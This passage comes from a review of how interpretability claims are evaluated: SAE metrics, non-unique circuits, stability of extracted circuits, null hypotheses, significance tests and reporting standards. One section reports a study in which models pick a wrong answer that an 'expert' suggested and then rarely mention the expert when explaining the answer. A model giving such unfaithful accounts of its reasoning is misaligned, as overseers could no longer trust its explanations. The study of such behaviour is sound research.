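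Klotz and colleagues report that, of the metrics they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is encouraging, but they tested SAEs only on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. An untrained SAE is also easier to distinguish from a trained one than Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAEs are. And a score based on labels has the same weakness as the chess catalogue, since features that nobody thought to label don't count toward it.

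Another proposal, tested on language models, needs no list of concepts. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that, if it is active on a text, it stays active when someone rewrites the text with the same meaning. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, they raised the number of latents that can be active at once from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved, but the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497. At the higher limit, the last few places go to latents with almost identical scores, so a slight change in wording is enough to change which of them are active.

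Huang and colleagues then changed the training so that latents active on the original text had to keep ranking above their close competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. The result gives SAE designers a specific fault to fix, which an average benchmark score rarely does. But they note that some rare latents may represent particular words or grammar, and those should switch off when the wording changes. An SAE with such latents should therefore not get a perfect sensitivity score.

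## Whether the scores single out one explanation

Even a valid metric can give several explanations the top score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens. It borrows the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe an explanation that is the only one to satisfy the criteria. When several explanations satisfy them, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't find the numbers by measuring the sum more precisely.

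If several different circuits pass the same tests, a good score for the published one doesn't show that the others are wrong. Yet researchers often write as if a behaviour had only one explanation, as when they refer to "the IOI circuit" in GPT-2 small.

### Two pathways for one job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of such explanations, gives a small example. A network has an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either of them is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

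A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. With the circuit $\{A\}$, component $B$ is set to 0, but $A$ still copies the input, so the output is still right. The same is true of $\{B\}$. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and have one component, and exchanging the names $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so neither faithfulness nor size can distinguish them. The circuit $\{A, B\}$ is also perfectly faithful, but it is larger. Choosing a smaller circuit would therefore rule out the only one that includes both pathways.

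To break the tie, the researcher can set one component to 1 while the input is 0:

| | Output when $X = 0$ | Same, with $A$ set to 1 | Same, with $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit $\{A\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Circuit $\{B\}$ leaves out $A$, so it predicts that setting $A$ to 1 has no effect. Doing so changes the network's output to 1, which rules out $\{B\}$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A, B\}$. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each component would have if the input were 1.

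The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit would also have ruled out $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, so the tie arises because the researcher tested only faithfulness and size. In a language model, those are often the only properties researchers can practically test.

If at least one explanation passes every test perfectly, adding tests can reduce the number that pass but can't increase it. Researchers therefore can't narrow several passing explanations to one by removing or loosening tests.

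### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their first example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks each input separately to see if it is the only one that is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so an explanation of the network should include which one it uses.

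The researchers first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value fitted the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron's activations can fit several interpretations equally well. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.25 as a 1, but an AND gate if they put the cut-off at 0.75.

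The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions therefore couldn't identify the algorithm here, although they had been enough to identify the circuit in the two-pathway example.

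These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous connection count as two, just as $\{A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ would in the earlier example. Some of the ambiguity also comes from allowing only logic gates as interpretations, since "half the number of inputs that are 1" describes the neuron above exactly. But even a small fraction of 45,500 would be many explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler or sparser ones still left more than one.

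When the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The 910,000 figure is an undercount, because they skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

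The implications for language models are unclear. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns many more tasks than that. But it also has far more components that could form alternative explanations. As a small step towards realistic networks, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

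### Different circuits from the same task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. They usually measure the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for two circuits that are both faithful but have a small overlap.

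In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five random words, then a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency bands and also from a mixture, which gave five conditions. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections one at a time, on three separate samples of words.

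In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by an average of 36.6%, and circuits from the same band by 38.5%. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore comes from running the extraction again. A low overlap between two such circuits is weak evidence that the model copies rare words by one mechanism and common words by another.

The researchers then tested what the differing connections do by starting with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those they had classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

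They also swapped activations between prompts with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used the same band. This is strong evidence for a shared mechanism because it doesn't depend on the extracted circuits.

These tests can detect two separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is clear. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a token at the start, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In these six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

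Circuits that share a mechanism can still differ in how well they substitute for one another. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and therefore including more of the useful connections. Results from their second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task and the accuracy difference was reversed in four of the five models.

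These differences between circuits would not have shown up in many studies because, like the original test of the IOI circuit, those studies keep or remove whole components instead of single connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this coarse test with the finer one on the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% with those connections alone and 85 percentage points higher under the coarse test. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The coarse test can therefore make a circuit look better. It also treats two circuits as identical if they connect the same components in different ways, so it can hide the fact that a circuit is not unique.

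### Different circuits from different settings

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale (2026) did roughly the reverse in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation on how those systems work. If a provider included a circuit in that documentation, would a second competent analyst, using the same software with different reasonable settings, file a compatible one?

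The study uses the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published work:

- the objective used to score connections
- how to ablate the rest of the network
- which corrupted prompts to use
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

One objective crashed every time. Just over half of the remaining 15,840 combinations of settings produced no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561 that did.

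A fixed piece of code then turned each circuit into a simple statement for the file, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". The flip rate is the chance that two of the analyses give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of analyses that lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is the total number of analyses. If six of ten analyses lead to "early" and four to "late", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. For the IOI circuits it was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the behaviour comes from many components in early layers, resulted from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that it comes from a few components in late layers, resulted from 28.5%. Requiring everyone to use the same metric would lower the flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice would lower it by at most about three percentage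 points.

The circuits themselves seem to disagree even more, with a median overlap of only 4% between pairs, but this figure depends heavily on their sizes. The circuits range from 10 connections to 10,000, and a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by 0.1%. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many connections as the smaller in about 47% of pairs. Those pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger.

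Size also affects the flip rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the part of each statement about layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovery methods do find something. However, the 27.1% includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 connections or more, and the statements drawn from these were always the same for circuits of equal size. The same is true of random circuits that large, because they touch every component in the model. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, which a person might hope to understand, the flip rate for the full statement was between 34% and 58% at each size.

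Mahale also checked whether the circuits do the same work, by comparing which sentences each one gets right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits can agree fairly often by chance. If each is right on 70% of sentences, and there is no relation between the two sets, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

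The agreement score was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means two circuits agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and offers this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

### How far the two studies conflict

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word from a repeated sequence | IOI |
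| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Overlap between circuits | 37–79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% on average in the four larger models | From 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |
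| Main test of function | Whether connections and activations work in other conditions | Whether circuits get the same sentences right |

The rates of agreement on individual examples don't establish a conflict, although they look very different. Two unrelated circuits that are each 88% accurate would agree on 79% of examples by chance, and two that are each 96% accurate would agree on 92%. The 78–93% agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues found is therefore about what one would expect even if their circuits' errors were unrelated. Their case for a shared mechanism has to rest on the other tests, which Mahale did not run.

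Mahale's circuits also differ much more in quality. An accuracy of 51% is about what guessing between the two names would give, so the smallest circuits can hardly do the task by themselves. They could still qualify because one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, rejected almost nothing, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from it. Comprehensiveness normally measures how much worse the model performs when a circuit is removed, so a circuit can score well without being able to do the task alone. Two circuits that can't do the task are not rival explanations in the sense that $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits, so poor circuits don't fully explain the low agreement.

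Mahale's paper is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale published the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes it less likely that the results were cherry-picked. Mahale also plans a repeat on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. The paper gives good evidence that the choice of settings can change what an analyst would report, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has many separate mechanisms for the task.

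A model can use different mechanisms for variants of what researchers call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful on the other variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant's sentences. Two different circuits may therefore reflect different mechanisms or an arbitrary choice among equivalent connections, and researchers have to test each circuit on the other's inputs to tell which.

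### Choosing among explanations that pass

One response is to accept that there are several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make identical predictions although they describe the world differently. Someone who only wants to predict a network's output may not care which faithful circuit they have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits. In the two-pathway example, a researcher would report that either component is enough.

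Reporting the set of circuits is more honest than reporting one, but the circuits are interchangeable only for the questions already tested. Circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ imply different results when a researcher changes $A$. Someone who knew only about $\{A\}$ and disabled it to remove a dangerous behaviour would find that the behaviour continued through $B$.

Mahale proposes a rule for regulatory filings that also doesn't require anyone to choose the correct analysis. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs all the combinations, and calculates the share $\pi^*$ that lead to the most common statement. At a tolerance of $\alpha$, the provider may file that statement only if

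$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree. The IOI statement fails with 41.1% agreement, and even the vaguest statement Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, fails with 72.9%.

The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to know which settings are best. But it measures reliability, not validity. Random circuits with 1,000 connections or more would get a perfect score, since they all lead to the same statement. A provider could also improve its score by listing fewer settings or writing an even vaguer statement, so a regulator would still need to judge whether the list was fair and the statement informative.

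Adding interventions deals with the problem more directly, because it can show that some of the explanations are wrong. Choosing the right interventions was easy with two components, but it is harder in a large network, which may have a backup pathway that is active only in some contexts. An experiment outside those contexts won't reveal it. The 159 mappings in the XOR network had also passed their interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. This would rule out $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, but it is a very demanding standard for a language model.

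Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a less demanding method, which is to extract a circuit at least three times and keep the connections that appear in most of the runs. In their own data, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Keeping only the connections found in all five was too strict, and in the largest model it recovered just 14% of that accuracy.

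A strict rule that keeps only the components found in every run can fail in the two-pathway example. If half of the runs return $\{A\}$ and the other half return $\{B\}$, the rule keeps nothing. A majority vote over an odd number of runs would keep whichever component happened to come up more often, and wouldn't reveal that there were two pathways. Combining all the runs would give the right answer here, but in a real model it would also include noise. About 90% of the connections specific to one condition in the largest Pythia model appeared in only one of three runs.

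Connections or components that recur may also not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example to the next, but they consisted largely of the same MLPs regardless of the task. Ablating the circuit for one task damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. A researcher who keeps only what recurs should therefore also check that removing it leaves performance on other tasks mostly intact.

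## Null hypotheses, error bars and reporting standards

Suppose a circuit recovers 87% of a model's performance. To judge that number, researchers need to know what a worthless circuit would score. This requires a null hypothesis, which is a specific account of how the result could arise without the thing they claim to have found. They also need error bars to show how much the 87% would change with different prompts.

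The null hypothesis determines what a test can show. Suppose a probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 70% accuracy. If the null is that the probe is guessing, its expected accuracy is 50%, and 70% is good evidence against the null. If the null is that any network with the same architecture would do as well, the researcher has to train the same kind of probe on networks with random weights. If those probes also reach 70%, the result is no evidence that the model learned anything about sentiment.

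### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The mistake was running many tests without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 10,000 places where nothing is happening, about 500 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

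*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they took the main directions along which these averages varied and measured how each correlated with the review's sentiment. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

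The correction for multiple tests was left out on purpose, and the correlations are not expected to survive it. The probe, however, does predict sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it. Each word still has a consistent representation in the network, as in the random transformers on which SAEs were trained, so the probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative.

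### Testing against random networks

The researchers propose a test that works for any interpretability method with a score. They apply the method to the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, then apply it to $B$ randomised networks to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 2 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. With 20 random networks, the p-value is below 0.05 only if the trained network scores higher than all of them, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

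The researchers compared probes on trained models with probes on randomised networks for three tasks, and the comparison supported some findings but not others. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. For this task, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, and the trained model's final layers still did clearly better.

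The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. It shows that a linear probe on averaged activations is a poor way to find out, because the words alone get it most of the way. Other nulls suit other claims:

| Null | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The architecture and the text | Training made a difference |
| Random layers above trained word vectors | The same, plus whatever the word vectors contain | The layers add something to the word vectors |
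| A partly trained copy of the model | What the model had learned by then | The finding depends on later training |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| A random rotation of one layer's activations | Everything that a linear probe can read | The finding depends on particular neurons |

The choice of null hypothesis depends on the claim being tested. For example, a linear probe can never beat a random rotation of the activations, because it can learn the rotated direction, so that null is useful only for claims about individual neurons.

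### A null that was too easy

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example in which two reasonable nulls lead to opposite conclusions. It studies what happens when a language model explains an answer it has already given. The model sees a multiple-choice question with an added sentence saying that a domain expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. They might still be using the expert's opinion internally, or they might be making up reasons to fit the answer.

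Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert chose. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on it also changed the model's explanation pass more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry, and the difference was significant with all three random seeds. Many papers would have reported these results without further tests.

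The stricter null was a direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels for which option the expert chose. This direction can't encode the expert's choice, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the expert's choice. Perhaps any fitted direction lies where activations vary a lot, so changing it disturbs the model more than changing a random direction does.

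Eftekharizadeh concludes that researchers should report only the excess over such a null:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the variable of interest and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the matched intervention that carries no information about it. If the effects are 10 and 7, the evidence for the claim is 3. A fourth model did pass on one measure, but the intervention had changed its activations by a different amount from the control, so the comparison wasn't fair.

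Failing such a test means only that the claim isn't established, because the models may use the expert's opinion in another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own test against random networks a low bar. Passing the test shows that a method responds to something the model learned, but this falls far short of showing that the explanation is right.

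The paper separates four ways an explanation can go wrong. The estimate may be noisy, for example because it changes with the random seed. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network badly, as a linear probe would if the model stored a variable on a curve. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researchers may measure one thing and claim another, for example by treating a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Ordinary statistics can reduce the noise, and good nulls can expose many of the mismatches between measurement and claim, but neither helps when several explanations fit equally well.

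### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues wrote hypothesis tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They covered three properties that people expect of a circuit:

- **Preservation.** The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model. If it does, each should beat the other on about half the prompts.
- **Localisation.** Nothing outside the circuit should carry the behaviour. Once the researchers remove the circuit, the outputs of what remains should be statistically independent of the original model's outputs.
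- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The researchers add random connections to the circuit to see how much removing a superfluous one changes the output, then compare each of the circuit's own connections with that.

Unlike most tests, the test of preservation uses the claim itself as its null hypothesis, that the circuit is as good as the model. A circuit passes if the data don't contradict this, so it can easily pass when there is too little data. A circuit that did worse than the model on 8 of 10 prompts would pass at the 5% level, because a fair coin flipped 10 times lands at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. A circuit that did worse on 80 of 100 would fail decisively. A report that a circuit passed is therefore of little use unless it gives the number of prompts. Shi and colleagues also offer easier tests, in which a circuit only has to do better than random circuits.

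"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applies its tests to six published circuits. The two that Tracr had compiled into a network's weights behaved as an ideal circuit should. The other four, including the IOI circuit, came from trained transformers and met the criteria only to varying degrees. The correct results on the compiled circuits, where the circuit was known, are some evidence that the tests work. The mixed results on the other four suggest that "circuit" is an idealisation when applied to trained models.

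### How much a circuit changes with the data

These tests take the circuit as given, but a researcher with slightly different prompts might have found another one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how large this problem is. They first calculated the exact effect of single connections in GPT-2 small by patching each connection on one prompt at a time. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts divided by the size of its mean, was often about 0.5. If a connection's average effect is 1, its effect on a typical prompt might therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

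With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching, the coefficient of variation often exceeded 1. The approximation shrinks the standard deviations, but it shrinks the means more. A connection's measured importance therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researcher used, even before an algorithm selects a circuit.

To see how this affects whole circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result would vary with new data. It builds a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the old one, so some appear several times and others not at all. They built 100 such datasets for each combination of model and task, and extracted a circuit from each. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a date with a later year.

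The mean overlap between pairs of these circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that overlap share about 72. Circuits from newly generated datasets were more alike, with a mean overlap of 0.790, as were those from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799. This order is surprising, because average scores from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size. Some of the instability may therefore come from how the researchers built the datasets.

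Changing the settings of the method had larger effects. For the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was obviously the better explanation. The evidence from IOI in the same model is weaker, because all seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and differences between bad explanations aren't very informative.

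Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they stress that this threshold is tentative. To reach it, two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89. The threshold also needs a limit on circuit size, because large circuits overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's connections would be expected to share about 81% of those connections and together cover about 99%. Their overlap would be about 0.82, so they would pass.

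The overlap also gives every connection the same weight, so it can be low even when a circuit's important connections are stable and only the unimportant ones change.

### How many tests are enough

Error bars are simpler for a score than for a circuit. Asiaee proposes the Certified Interventional Fidelity framework for any score that comes from intervening on a network. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. They then define a score between 0 and 1 for a single test, such as the 1 or 0 that each swap contributes to interchange intervention accuracy. The quantity to estimate is $\theta$, the average score over all these inputs and interventions.

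As with interchange intervention accuracy, the average depends on how often the tests swap each value. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The tests swapped some of these units' values between two images, in both the original and the simplified network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, it agreed 68.9% of the time.

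Researchers can run only some of the possible tests, so they estimate $\theta$ by the average score $\hat\theta_n$ on $n$ random ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far off this can be. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, they therefore need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

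For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the estimate should be within 5 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is also 0.05, and

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0025} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 737.8$$

so they need 738 tests. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tests, or about 2,950.

Researchers who examine many components need more tests per component, because each component adds another chance of error. The simplest correction divides $\delta$, the allowed probability of error, by the number of components. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the requirement from 738 tests per head to 1,732.

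### Looking at the results early

The calculation assumes that researchers choose $n$ in advance and look at the result once. In practice, they often check after 100 tests, see a promising number, and decide whether to continue. A 95% interval can miss the true value 5% of the time at each check, so someone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time overall.

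Asiaee's solution is to divide the 5% among all the checks that could ever take place. The check after $n$ tests gets

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

which adds up to exactly $\delta$ over all $n$, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots = \pi^2/6$. Each check now has a tiny allowance for error, so its interval has to be wider. After 738 tests the margin is about 0.109 instead of 0.05, and bringing it down to 0.05 takes 4,172 tests. In return, the researchers can look whenever they like and stop whenever they like.

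That takes many tests, but a second method often needs far fewer. It assigns each possible value of the average an imaginary gambler, who bets that the value is wrong. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The researchers can therefore rule out any value whose gambler makes that much. When the scores hardly vary, gamblers who bet against wrong values make money quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

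Asiaee tested circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task by restoring a few attention heads' activations in a corrupted prompt and measuring how much of the logit difference came back. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the difference on average. Showing that the true average was at least 90% took 1,875 tests with the wider Hoeffding bound and 102 with the betting method.

A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% on average, and 110 tests were enough to certify that it recovers at least 90%. This certificate doesn't show that the three heads explain the behavior as well as the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The test is easy because it restores the three heads in a network that is otherwise intact, so everything downstream of them still works. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the overshoot that would reveal missing heads. More tests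 would narrow the interval around 96.4% without fixing either problem. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that a metric captures the right notion of mechanistic truth.

### What a paper should report

Several groups have proposed reporting standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should then report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, which nulls the explanation beats and whether other explanations fit equally well. Testing against a null need not take much compute, since shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, so someone reading the passages that most activate a latent in order to generate hypotheses would not need to report a p-value.

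Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's insides should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose one neuron causes the masculine word, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean that the model is biased, or it might respond to men. Researchers can't tell which by testing the model on sentences like those in the training data. The claim of bias becomes falsifiable once they say what would refute it, such as finding that the neuron is equally active for men who aren't doctors.

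A reproducible claim, in their sense, also holds on inputs unlike those that suggested it. A predictive claim lets researchers anticipate which inputs will make the model fail. In a small example, Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit to design sentences with repeated names that made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often.

A researcher can still avoid refutation by changing the experiment until something works. To prevent this, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three groups: one for developing the methods, one for settling choices such as which layer to change, and one for a single final test. Choosing the layer where the intervention works best and then reporting its effect on the same questions would make the result look stronger than it is. If a method fails the final test, the researcher reports the failure and doesn't try a replacement on the same data.

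### Checking other people's work

Standards like these have little effect if nobody checks whether researchers follow them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that peer review isn't enough. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks perform group operations. A third study later found that both were partly right. Replications, failed experiments and criticisms often appear only in forum posts or chat servers, where other researchers may never find them.

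One proposal is continuous review, in which researchers can add results to a shared platform at any time after a paper appears. Experts would gradually turn the lessons from these results into guidelines that anyone can revise, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. The early guidelines are fairly basic. For example, to guard against cherry-picking, an auditor would check whether the researchers used random examples and reported negative cases. Biology and medicine have comparable standards for reporting gene-expression experiments and for grading clinical evidence.

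The proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless people took part. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. An auditor ticking "compared with a random baseline" would have approved the random direction in Eftekharizadeh's study, although the scrambled labels showed that this baseline was too weak.

Software can do some of the checking. MechEvalAgent uses AI agents to examine an interpretability study's code and data along with its text. This could catch a reported score that the code doesn't reproduce, or an experiment that the paper describes but nobody ran. Judging whether a study used the right null hypothesis is harder to automate, because the right null depends on what else could have produced the result.

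## Simplicity as a criterion: proofs and description length

A complete printout of a network's calculations would pass almost any test of faithfulness, because it gives the right outputs, includes every component the network uses and predicts the result of every intervention. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. It is accurate, causal and falsifiable, but it compresses nothing, so it doesn't help anyone understand the network.

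Many scores favor explanations that come closer to a full copy of the network. Circuits usually score higher as they grow, and causal scrubbing gives 100% to a hypothesis that everything is relevant. A minimality test can remove parts that a circuit doesn't need, but the full network would also pass that test if it used all its parts. Some researchers therefore penalize explanations for their length, so that extra detail improves the score only if it adds enough accuracy to outweigh the penalty.

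### Turning an explanation into a proof

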